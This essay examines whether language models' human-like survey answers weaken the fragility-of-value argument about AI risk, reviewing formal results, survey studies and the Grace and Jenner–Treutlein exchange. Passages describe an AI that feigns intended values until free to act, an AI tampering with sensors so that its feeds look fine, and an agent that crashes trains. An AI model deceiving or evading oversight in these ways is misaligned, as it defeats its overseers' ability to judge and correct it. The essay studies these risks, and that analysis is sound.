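# Do Human-Like Survey Answers from Language Models Weaken the Fragility-of-Value Argument?

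## What does the fragility-of-value argument claim?

The fragility-of-value argument is that a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) whose values differ only slightly from ours would produce a future nearly worthless to us. It is one of the older arguments for expecting advanced AI to go badly. The usual starting point is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. The essay appeared years before machines could give sensible answers to questions in plain English. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do this, and researchers give them multiple-choice opinion surveys that a sample of people has already answered. The models' answers often fall among the answers that people gave. Some take this as a sign that the errors in an AI's values will be no larger than the differences between one person and another,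 and that the old argument has therefore lost much of its force.

Whether they are right depends on what the argument requires, which is more than the slogan "value is fragile" suggests. Below, a value system is whatever determines how an agent ranks outcomes. Calculations represent it as a function that gives each outcome a number.

### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. His best-known example is boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with nearly all of human value, lacking only boredom, would find the single experience that scores highest and replay it until the end of time. Each moment might be splendid by our standards, but the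 future as a whole would be a waste.

Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that knows exactly which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery when there is no friend and no discovery. In a second case, an agent cares about real discoveries but not about experience, so it keeps making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this second kind of agent is possible.

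Yudkowsky claims that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would destroy all value, but he adds that "not every single blow will shatter all value". This leaves open how many dimensions are critical in this way, and whether a real AI's errors are likely to affect one of them.

Yudkowsky also answers two likely objections. The first is that his worry is provincial, since a galaxy of beings quite unlike us might find great value in their own pursuits. He would welcome such a galaxy, and he expects strange beings with pleasures he cannot share if things go right. If the future does not inherit human values, he expects something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips. The second objection is that any intelligent mind would find endless repetition pointless. He replies that any efficient agent will explore for a while because it may find something better, but will keep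 using its best option once further search is no longer worthwhile. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans. An agent without that desire would not see its absence as a mistake to fix, because it would be judging by its own values.

The essay illustrates its conclusion with some vivid cases, but Yudkowsky says openly that it leaves most of the supporting argument to several years of earlier posts. He set out the claim more carefully in a later wiki entry, *Complexity of value* (2016), which separates complexity from fragility. Complexity is the thesis that human values contain a great deal of information that no short formula could generate. Fragility is the further thesis that value falls off quickly when the specification changes. If an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, he suggests, an AI with 950 of them might create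 none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example because the missing bytes specified that there must be a conscious observer.

Human values could be complex without being fragile. A long shopping list is complex, for example, but losing one line removes only one item. The distinction matters for language models because Yudkowsky framed complexity as a problem for an AI that must be complete from the start, with no flood of further data from humans, and language models learn from such data. Their fluency with human morals is therefore evidence against the worry that someone would have to write our values down by hand. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when an AI's copy of those values is slightly wrong.

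Why should one missing piece cost nearly everything, and not just its share? Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, offer a simple model. Their subject is human civilisation after it has avoided extinction, not errors in an AI, but the structure carries over. Suppose the value of a future is a product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored between 0 and 1:

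V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the expected average is one half for any number of factors, but the expected product is (1/2)ⁿ. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. A future with perfect scores on four factors and zero on the fifth has a value of zero.

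If the factors added instead of multiplying, that last future would have kept four fifths of its value. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on whether human values multiply, and Moorhouse and MacAskill do not prove that they do. They point to individual lives, where someone with health, money and friends who also suffers severe depression may be much closer to an ordinary life than to an excellent one. This example reasonably supports the claim that a single flaw can cause a large loss, but not a total one, since few people would call such a life worthless.

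### The general form, and two claims that travel with it

Writers on AI risk have since stated the claim for any two agents, human or machine, whose values differ slightly. If someone optimizes the future very intensely for agent A's values, then by default we should expect it to be worth little by agent B's. If "slightly different" is a symmetrical relation, A should likewise expect little from a future optimized just as intensely for B's values.

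The claim depends on the word "intensely". Strong optimization, as the term is used below, means a search over so many options that the chosen outcome is an extreme by the searcher's own standard. In everyday work, an assistant that is helpful, harmless and honest would mostly do the same things as one with a slightly skewed idea of what those three words mean. The worry is that their choices would diverge at the extremes, a pattern called extremal Goodhart. The familiar paperclip example doesn't show this dependence on strong optimization, because even someone who pursued paperclips lazily would produce little that humans care about. The example is also a poor guide to the effects of small differences in values, because a love of paperclips is very different from human values.

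People often confuse fragility with the claim that agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions would have different values on reflection, meaning the values they would endorse after long, well-informed thought. Either claim could be true without the other. People with a wide range of temperaments might reason their way to the same values, in which case their starting differences would not matter, even though any difference that survived the reasoning would matter enormously. Or reflection might leave people with different values, and the futures they then built might be perfectly acceptable to one another. It takes both claims to conclude that you should expect little from a future optimized for your neighbour's values on reflection. Surveys record current opinions, so anyone who reasons from survey answers to the far future makes some assumption about reflection, usually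 without stating it.

The other companion claim is that real agents will optimize this hard once they have the technology. In the standard picture, an AI maximizes a single function, cares about the distant future as much as tomorrow, and always has a use for more resources. A capable agent need not be like this. It might care about how it acts as well as about what results, or get nearly all it wants from a small share of the available resources. Fragility could therefore be true in theory but have no practical effect, because no human or machine ever optimizes in the required way.

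### Fragility as a sensitivity

Fragility is how much the worth of an outcome changes when something at the start changes slightly. The question "Is human value fragile?" is therefore incomplete until we specify what changes at the start and what process leads from there to the outcome.

Yudkowsky's cases describe deleting a term from the function that a perfect maximizer maximizes. Altering a few of the examples from which a system learns its values is a different kind of change, because the learning process may dampen or magnify the effect. Some critics of the argument doubt that errors in learned values would resemble a missing dimension of value at all.

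The process that acts on a value function matters just as much. A flawed value function has different effects in a maximizer, which picks the highest-scoring option, than in a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent. The effects differ again in a machine that asks permission before any drastic step. Two people can agree entirely about human values and still disagree about fragility, because one pictures a single system taking charge overnight and the other many imperfect systems under constant repair.

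Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. A function f represents human values and a function g represents the agent's, and each assigns every state of the world a number from 0 to 1. Researchers test whether g is close enough to f, and if it passes, they release the agent to optimize the world. As the agent's power grows without limit, probability concentrates on the states that g ranks highest. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if this drives human value to its lowest possible level no matter how the agent concentrates probability.

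The simplest version of the test caps the share of states on which f and g may disagree. When humans rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic g can pass if the cap allows disagreement on even one state. The paper's example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
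| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans on three of the four settings, and it crashes the trains. A second version replaces the handful of states with a continuous world. The researchers can require g to match f as closely as they like, over as large a share of that world as they like, short of perfection. A catastrophic g still exists, and adding a very thin spike to f at the state humans like least produces one.

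These theorems show that bad value functions can pass the test, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues stress this and call the spiked function "not particularly natural". Estimating the probability requires an assumption about which functions training tends to produce. A natural guess is that it favours simple ones, but they point out that the choice of reference computer for measuring simplicity can then make the probability arbitrarily high or low.

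The result also changes with the meaning of "close". A plain-language companion to the paper, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, mentions a stricter test that does shut out the worst cases: a cap on the largest gap between f and g anywhere. The reason takes one line. Let ε be the cap, let x be the state the agent likes best and let y be the state humans like best. Then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ f(y) − 2ε

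and so perfect optimization of the wrong function costs humans at most 2ε. With a cap of 0.01, they lose no more than 0.02 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Human value is fragile, then, if "slightly different" means different in few places, and robust if it means nowhere different by much. The trouble, as the companion piece goes on to say, is that nobody seems able to guarantee the stricter condition, because one small local change to g can break it.

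Yudkowsky's examples all leave out something people value, but Cross and colleagues argue that even an agent that cares about everything on the human list can cause harm. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Buying better ingredients means serving fewer people. If the agent's rate of exchange between the two is far enough from ours, it can serve as many meals as the budget allows to customers who hate them. How much people lose depends on which outcomes are possible. The worst such an agent can do is choose the outcome people would rate lowest among those where one good can increase only if another decreases. If even that outcome is decent, a wrong rate of exchange does little harm.

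### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in hand, the argument as it applies to AI looks like this:

1. An AI's value system will differ from ours by some amount.
2. Under strong optimization, even a small difference destroys most of the value of the outcome by our standard.
3. Such optimization will happen, and an AI with a differing value system will steer it.
4. Nobody will be able to correct the result.

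If all four hold, the future will be worth little to us.

Premise 1 looks nearly undeniable, since an exact copy would be a remarkable achievement. The important questions are how large the difference is and where it falls. A small target does not by itself imply a miss. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to the essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but many such machines exist because engineers were trying to build them.

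Premise 2 is the claim that value is fragile. The boredom case and the railway junction are good reasons to believe that some small differences are ruinous, but the argument also requires that the differences training actually leaves behind are ruinous.

Premise 3 is the prediction about real agents, plus the claim that the optimizing agent's values are off. Premise 4 comes from the same 2009 essay, where Yudkowsky warns that once the physical carriers of our values are gone, they will "not come back", because nothing will be left that wants them back. Cross and colleagues build this premise into their model, in which researchers test the agent once, release it, and never get another chance. As long as developers can retrain or withdraw a system, premise 4 is false of that system, and mistakes in its values are ordinary mistakes. The premise is about a later time when developers can no longer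 do either.

### What a survey of a language model can reach

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, its developers run an enormous amount of text through it, much of it from the web and books, and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word. This stage doesn't instruct the model what to believe, but a program that predicts newspaper columns and forum arguments well must have learned a good deal about what different sorts of people say. Post-training then shapes the model's tone, its refusals and the opinions it states. Typically, the developers train it on sample conversations, collect rankings of its answers from human raters or other models, and adjust it to give answers more like those that rank higher. Cross and colleagues describe the human rankings as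 a partial encoding of human values.

Researchers survey such a model by giving it a question with lettered answer options and asking for a letter in reply. They can ask the question many times and count the replies, or read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter. Either method gives a distribution of answers to the question, such as 60% "agree" and 40% "disagree", which they can compare with the percentages from the human sample. Some researchers also instruct the model to answer as a particular kind of person would.

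Suppose each of a model's survey answers, taken singly, is one that some of the people surveyed also gave. This result bears only on premise 1, because it measures how far the model's stated answers are from people's. Even there the evidence is indirect, because a stated answer is not a value system. The result doesn't test what a small difference does under strong optimization, since a model that picks option B has not searched a vast space of futures for the one it ranks highest. It also gives no evidence about whether anyone will give an AI enough power to bring about such a future, or whether they could take that power back.

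The survey evidence could still matter a good deal. The larger the gap between an AI's values and ours in premise 1, the less premise 2 has to establish. If an AI's values were unlike those of any person who ever lived, the argument would hardly need fragility, because almost any serious pursuit of such values would leave us with little. But if the answers do reflect the model's values, and those values are about as far from mine as my neighbour's are, the argument needs premise 2 in its most demanding form, on which even a gap that small is enough to ruin the future. This claim isn't specific to machines, so it would count equally against letting any other human being, however decent, optimize the future. Some people accept this. Those who cannot have a reason to doubt premise 2, at least for gaps that small.

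The surveys cannot provide the guarantee in the one-line proof above. That bound requires a cap on the largest gap anywhere, and a survey covers only the questions someone thought to ask people.

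## What does it mean for a model's answers to fall inside the human range, and do they?

The claim that a language model's survey answers fall inside the human range can mean at least three things, some much easier to satisfy than others.

- Answer by answer: on each question, some of the people surveyed gave the same answer as the model.
- As a distribution: if researchers ask each question many times, the model's spread of answers is as close to the whole population's as the spread of some human group, such as pensioners or Democrats.
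- As a whole pattern: the model's full set of answers is one that a single person might hold.

Suppose a survey has three questions with two options each. Half the population answers AAA and the other half BBB, perhaps because A is always the religious answer and B the secular one. If a model answers ABA, half the population agrees with it on each question, so each answer is inside the human range, but nobody gives all three of its answers.

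Over many runs, a model that in effect flips a coin on every question splits evenly between A and B, so it matches the population's distribution on each question perfectly. But only a quarter of its runs come out as AAA or BBB, and the rest are patterns that nobody in the population holds.

### Answer by answer

When a survey has fixed options, almost any respondent's answers fall inside the human range, even answers chosen by rolling a die. Survey designers offer an option because they expect some people to choose it, and with thousands of respondents nearly every option attracts somebody.

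Almost the only way for a model to fall outside the human range is to refuse to answer. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models each value and opinion question from the European Social Survey 20 times. The survey interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in about 21% of attempts, GPT-5.5 in about 5% and DeepSeek V4 in about 1%. Even these refusals partly resemble human behavior. The researchers set aside eight questions that not every model would answer, and four of them were among the questions that people most often left blank.

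Falling inside the human range means more when the respondent can give any answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most of the models answered 96 such prompts eight times each. For comparison, he used a psychology exercise from around 2004 in which American undergraduates listed all the members of a category they could think of. He took the first item on each student's list. In the 14 categories with a complete record of the students' answers, he took each model's most frequent answer, and 92% of these were things that at least one student had also named.

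That is a real result, because a model could have named any word. But it doesn't bear directly on values, since nobody's morals depend on which tree they think of. The figure also needs a human comparison, because a new student would sometimes name a tree that nobody in the original group thought of. I'd guess new students score no higher than the high nineties, but Parikh's figure doesn't depend on that guess.

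In the same data, the models' answers were distributed very differently from the students'. The models' top answer took 75% of their votes on average, against 34% for the students' top answer, and the two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. Oak made up 95% of all the models' answers for a tree and 31% of the students' first answers. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students but came up only 3 times in 828 model answers. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States. The models, which have no home country, named it twice in 820 answers, a difference unrelated to how concentrated their answers were.

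So a set of models can give almost nothing but human answers and still look very unlike a human population.

### As a distribution

To compare distributions, researchers need a number for how far apart two spreads of answers are. The measure that many later studies adopted comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. It uses the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Imagine the answers as piles of earth, one pile for each option. The distance is the least work it takes to turn one set of piles into the other, where moving all the earth by one option costs 1. For a question with N ordered options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, and the score is

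score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The researchers average this over all the questions. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and a score of 0 means they sit entirely at opposite ends of the scale.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because the order of the options matters. Suppose every person answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to people than one that always answers "not at all", but many standard measures score the two as equally wrong.

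For example, on a four-point scale, 10% of a population might choose option 1, 40% option 2, 40% option 3 and 10% option 4.

| Respondent | Share choosing options 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair four-sided die | 25, 25, 25, 25% | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| A subgroup that leans to one end | 40, 40, 10, 10% | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| A model that always picks option 3 | 0, 0, 100, 0% | 0.7 | 0.77 |
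| One person who picks option 2 or 3 | all on that option | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| One person who picks option 1 or 4 | all on that option | 1.5 | 0.50 |

To turn the population's answers into those of the model that always picks option 3, we move 10% of them two steps (from option 1), 40% one step (from option 2) and 10% one step (from option 4). This is an average of 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7 steps per answer out of a possible 3, so the score is 0.77. For the subgroup, we only need to move 30% of the answers from option 1 to option 3, an average of 0.6 steps per answer.

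No single person can score above 0.77 here, because a person gives one answer and the population gives several. The model is therefore as central as a person can be, yet it is further from the population than a subgroup that leans heavily to one end. The die, which answers at random, scores higher than both. A respondent may therefore score low only because it gives the same answer each time, or high only because it answers at random.

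In an early study, Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls of American adults that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life. They put these questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the models' answers with those of the general public and 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups' answers were closer to the general public's than any model's were. Most of the models differed from the general public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

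Taken at face value, this puts the answer distributions of all nine models outside the human range. The arithmetic in the table explains part of the result. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, so it could not match any group's distribution on questions that divide people. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it instead with the most common answer in each group, it came close to the typical views of liberals and moderates. But the arithmetic doesn't explain everything, because the untuned models also fell short of every human group, even though they did not concentrate their probability on one answer in this way.

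Whether to compare a model with a group of people depends on what you want to know. A company that hopes to replace a poll with a language model needs the model to match a population, including the spread of its answers. The fragility argument is about an agent with one value system, so the natural comparison is with one person. For that argument, I would give little weight to a model's score on matching the distribution of human answers, whether the score is good or bad.

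Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison beyond the United States in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morals. They put the questions to one model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and compared the probability it gave each answer with the percentage of people in each country who chose that answer. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

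A ranking of countries by how closely their answers match a model's will always put some country first, even if the model's answers resemble nobody's. Individual questions are more informative. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Many people share the model's preference for democracy, but opinion in all three countries is far more divided.

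Later work mostly agreed with these two studies. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and found that most studies using American polls reported a mismatch between models and people. Several found that the models leaned politically left. The models in those studies are now very old.

### Recent models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, in seven languages. They report a gap instead of a score. For questions with ordered options, the gap is the Wasserstein distance divided by its maximum, so a gap of 0.3 corresponds to a score of 0.7. When the prompt gave no hint about nationality and each model was compared with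 people interviewed in the same language, the average gap ranged from 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models were asked to predict how a person from a given country would answer, the average gap fell to between 0.27 and 0.29.

The study's count of responses works out to one answer per question for each model, country and prompt style, so it compares single answers with whole populations, as the lower rows of the table do. In that invented population, the average person has a gap of 0.29 from the population as a whole. By that standard, a gap of 0.32 to 0.35 looks like that of a slightly eccentric person. The comparison is only suggestive, since the real questions have different numbers of options and divide people differently. To settle the matter, we would need the average gap between individual respondents and their compatriots on the same 101 questions.

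Models can also be compared with people on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies by their average answers on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person" landed in the Catholic European part of the map, though their answers clustered far more tightly than people's do. By this measure they are well inside the human range, but the map reduces a whole questionnaire to two averages, and an average can look human when the answers behind it don't. For example, the ABA model from the start of this section would fall between the religious and secular halves of its population.

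A model's average answer can fall inside the human range and still be a bad one, because that range includes suspicion and error. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, gave four open models 126 statements from psychological questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and found that their average agreement partly matched published human averages. The models moderately agreed, as people do, with statements that the truth is hidden from the public, averaging 3.8 on a five-point scale. They mostly rejected the statements about UFOs, averaging 2.2.

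### Agreement with individual people

All these comparisons set a model against a group or a country, but Wightman and colleagues compared each of their ten models with every respondent separately. For each question, they took the model's most common answer over the 20 attempts, counted the steps between it and the person's answer, and divided by the number of options. They subtracted the result from 1 to get an agreement score, which they averaged over questions and then over people.

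On the questions that all ten models answered, the averages ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated and from more Western countries. Durmus and colleagues found a similar pattern with an older model and other surveys.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well two Europeans agree with each other, and even that comparison can mislead, because a model that always gives the same answer can score higher than a pair of people. In the four-point population in the table, the model that always picks option 3 is on average 0.7 steps from a person, so its agreement score is 1 − 0.7/4 = 0.825. Two people drawn at random are 0.86 steps apart on average, which gives 0.785. The die is 1.1 steps away on average and gets 0.725.

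So the die, which beat the model easily on the Wasserstein score, now comes last. The model that always gives a middling answer agrees with people better than people agree with each other. (The two scales also differ. Because Wightman and colleagues divide by the number of options, and not by one fewer, complete disagreement on a four-point question still earns 0.25, and nobody should set their 0.75 beside a 0.75 from OpinionQA.)

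If Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to agree with the average European as well as another European does, this would be good evidence that its answers are moderate. It would not be evidence that people commonly give that combination of answers, because someone who gave the most moderate answer to all 47 questions might be rare.

### As a whole pattern

In a real survey, the practical test is whether a model's answers go together in the way people's answers do. Requiring that some respondent gave the same full set of answers would be too strict. Even if all 47 questions in the European study had only four options each, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ possible patterns. With 50,116 respondents, nearly every person's pattern is probably unique, so most people would also fall outside the human range by that standard.

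Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured this with 143 questions from the World Values Survey and four small open models (LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He ran the whole questionnaire as a single conversation, repeated it many times, and treated each conversation as one respondent. He then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlate. Among people, for example, those who want religion to play a larger part in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. This gives one table of correlations for the people and another for the model. The self-correlation distance is a single number for the difference between the two tables.

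Human populations are his yardstick. Between pairs of countries, this distance ran from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran).

Libovický's most striking case is Mistral when it reasoned in writing before each answer. Its average answers matched Americans' well, with a mean squared difference of 0.022, while Western countries differ from one another by 0.009 to 0.024. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, far larger than the distance between any two human populations. The match in averages also depended on how the model chose its words. When he had it always pick the most probable next word instead of sampling, the difference in averages rose to 0.188, more than the difference between Americans and Iranians.

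Mistral's answers were too strongly correlated with one another. The overall strength of its correlations was 2.80, against about 1.66 for people, as if each conversation were with someone who fit a stereotype exactly. With the same style of prompt, LLaMA 3's correlations were about as strong as people's, at 1.70, but its distance from Americans was still 1.29, so it linked the wrong questions. Across all four models and both styles of prompt, the distances from Americans ran from 1.17 to 2.13, all above the human range of 0.64 to 0.95.

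I find this the best evidence against the claim that models have human patterns of answers, but it has two weaknesses. First, the human correlations come from between 1,200 and 3,036 people per country, while Libovický recommends sampling a few dozen conversations per model. Correlations from so few conversations are noisy, so even a perfect imitator would look somewhat different from people. Second, differences between conversations with one model are not the same as differences between people. A model that gives identical answers every time has no correlations to measure, yet its answers could exactly match those of a real person. The test is good at detecting a poor imitation of a population, but for the fragility argument we would rather know whether one conversation's answers could have come from one person. Someone could find out by hiding one of the model's answers, predicting it from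 the others with human data, and checking whether the prediction fails more often than it does for real people.

Larger and newer models do much better when researchers tell them whom to imitate. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The researchers gave 47 chatbot-style models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the profiles of 100 of these employees and asked the models to answer as each person would. The profiles included age, education, position and sector. The researchers combined the spread of answers to each question, the correlations between questions and some other statistics into a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

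The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813. A second sample of 100 real people, scored the same way, did worse than the best models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that with only 100 respondents, the score can't rank the best models against real people. The best simulated samples are therefore about as lifelike as the test can detect.

Two further findings limit what we can conclude from this. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method, scored 0.824, slightly above the best model. It used other respondents' answers to the same survey to copy how often people choose each answer and which answers go together. It did not read the questions, so something can reproduce a human pattern of answers without holding any values. Newer models were also no better at the task. In 5 of the 10 product lines the researchers followed, the latest release scored significantly worse than an earlier one,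 and in none did it score better by more than chance would explain.

Imitating a particular person is harder than imitating a sample. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe an experiment in which Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans and tested the simulations on General Social Survey questions they had not seen. Because people don't always give the same answers, Park's team compared each simulation's accuracy with how consistently the real person answered when asked again. Simulations based on interviews came close to matching that consistency, and those based only on demographic facts did worse. These results measure how well a model can imitate someone else. The Lithuanian study did not test how a model answers when it isn't assigned a role.

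### Which claims hold, and for which models

Taken one at a time, the answers of practically every model that will respond, from the oldest to the newest, fall inside the human range. People most often mean this when they remark that a chatbot's opinions look like somebody's, but answers picked at random from the survey's options would also meet this standard.

When answers are compared as distributions, all nine models in OpinionQA fell outside the human range, partly because of how the comparison works. For models from 2026, the evidence best supports the view that their answers are about as central as an ordinary person's, and closest to those of educated, prosperous Westerners. I think this is likely but not established for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the recent Claude models, because the human comparison relies on an invented population. It is much less likely that any of them, asked without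 a persona, matches a whole population as well as a large human group does, because their answers vary so little.

Libovický tested four small models on their own answers, and those answers, taken together, did not fall inside the human range. The strongest recent models can produce a lifelike sample of Lithuanian employees on request. As far as I can tell, it is still an open question whether the answers they give for themselves fit together as one person's do. An argument about AI values most needs evidence on this question, because someone who says that a model's values are no further from mine than my neighbour's are is comparing the model with a person who holds a whole set of opinions at once.

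## Why might human-like answers weaken the argument?

Suppose someone settles that open question in the models' favour by showing that the strongest models, when given no role to play, give sets of answers that one person might hold. Anyone reassured by this can draw on an argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, wrote three months before ChatGPT's release. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something as bad.

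### A region instead of a point

Grace's starting point is that people would arguably still want somewhat different things after any amount of reflection. If so, "human values" covers a region of value systems, with yours at one point and your neighbour's at another. An AI whose values fall inside that region is, from your point of view, much like another human. If it shapes the long-run future, you should expect the result to be no worse than if other people had shaped it.

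Suppose a future shaped by your own values is worth 1 to you, and one shaped by a typical other person's values is worth w. If w is 0.9, you lose little if an AI inside the region shapes the future. If w is 0.01, you lose nearly everything, but the same would be true with almost any other person in the AI's place, so the AI doesn't add to the danger in either case.

Grace allows for an exception, such as when w is one millionth and you had expected to steer a thousandth of the world's resources yourself. Nearly all the value you expected would then come from your own thousandth, so an AI that took it would ruin the future for you even if it was as decent as your neighbour. She thinks it is far from obvious that these conditions hold, and adds that if they do, you should worry about more general problems than AI.

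The comparison also has to be like with like. One AI in sole charge should be set against one person in sole charge, not against billions of people who bargain with and outvote one another, and who may do much better than either. The AI must also be a typical member of the region, because the region includes the cruellest person alive. (Whether it would be safe to put even a typical person in charge is a separate question about human beings.)

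Grace then argues for a wider region. A person might end up with different values depending on accidents of how they reflected, so a slightly misaligned AI could match some version of that person. Incentives can also keep agents in line across a larger set of values than people actually hold. She points out that even particularly evil people usually avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. She expects this larger set to shrink as the agent becomes more capable, but not to vanish.

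If she is right, the fact that an AI's values will differ from ours isn't enough to predict doom. The prediction also depends on how large the difference is, and nobody knows how small a difference would be safe.

Survey results seem to provide the missing measurement, since they express a model's distance from people in units of human disagreement. The measurement is imperfect because Grace's region consists of values on reflection, while surveys record current answers. Still, if a model's answers even roughly reflect its values, human-like answers are some evidence that those values are in or near the region.

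### How large is the error likely to be?

Grace uses d for the gap between the values people train an AI to have and the values it ends up with. She gives two reasons why d might be large. The first is that an AI trained on a finite number of examples will not learn the true function exactly. The second is that training might produce what she calls a monster, a system with some quite different goal that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act. In that case d could be any size.

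If developers avoid the monster, she finds it plausible that d is very small. People also seem to learn much of their morality from examples, so the differences between people come from a process that resembles training, and an AI's errors might be about as large as those differences. Developers could probably improve on the human process if they wanted to, for example by using more data.

One weakness of this argument is that children do not learn from examples alone. They also share many inherited traits, which settle much of what the examples leave open. Yudkowsky remarks that evolution happened to give people a taste for novelty, and a learner without that taste might draw a different lesson from the same childhood. But a language model is trained on an enormous number of complaints about boredom, so it can learn that people have this taste without inheriting it.

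Grace's best-known point is that we should expect a system trained on a lot of data to imitate something imperfectly, with small errors. Yudkowsky's examples instead remove one component of human value entirely. She thinks "fragile" is an odd word for what these examples show, since they tell us little about the effects of smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face at all.

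Machines that learn to draw faces from photographs do not leave out the nose. Grace showed eight portraits, which she says she did not hand-pick, from a website of computer-generated faces. She reported that almost none of the site's faces have anything blatantly wrong with them, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, much as an adult writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace suspects that in 2009, writing values down from memory seemed closer to what people would actually do.

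She also says she can't describe a slight but catastrophic difference in values that a well-trained AI might plausibly have. Would it be a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy? Cross and colleagues have since offered a candidate, the restaurant run at the wrong rate of exchange.

The comparison with faces is good evidence against the idea that AI values go wrong because somebody leaves an item off a list. It is weaker evidence that learned values have no serious errors, because people can see at a glance that a face is wrong but would not notice most of the mistakes they worry about in an AI's values.

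### The reply from Jenner and Treutlein

The AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) replied to Grace seven weeks later in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* and accepted much of her argument. They agree that optimizing a value function loses little value if the function is close to the true one everywhere, the case covered by the one-line proof in the first section. They also think that people's values mostly differ in this harmless way.

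They expect an AI's errors to look different. Its value function would be almost perfect in simple cases that people understand easily, and completely wrong in some others. Their main example is an AI that tampers with sensors. Suppose people judge outcomes from camera feeds and instruments, and train the AI on those judgments. In ordinary cases, things are good when the feeds look good, so the AI learns a value function that ranks outcomes sensibly. If it then becomes able to fake the feeds, the same function gives a high score to a world in which everything has gone wrong but the screens look fine. Any human would hate this outcome if they knew about it, whatever their politics or religion.

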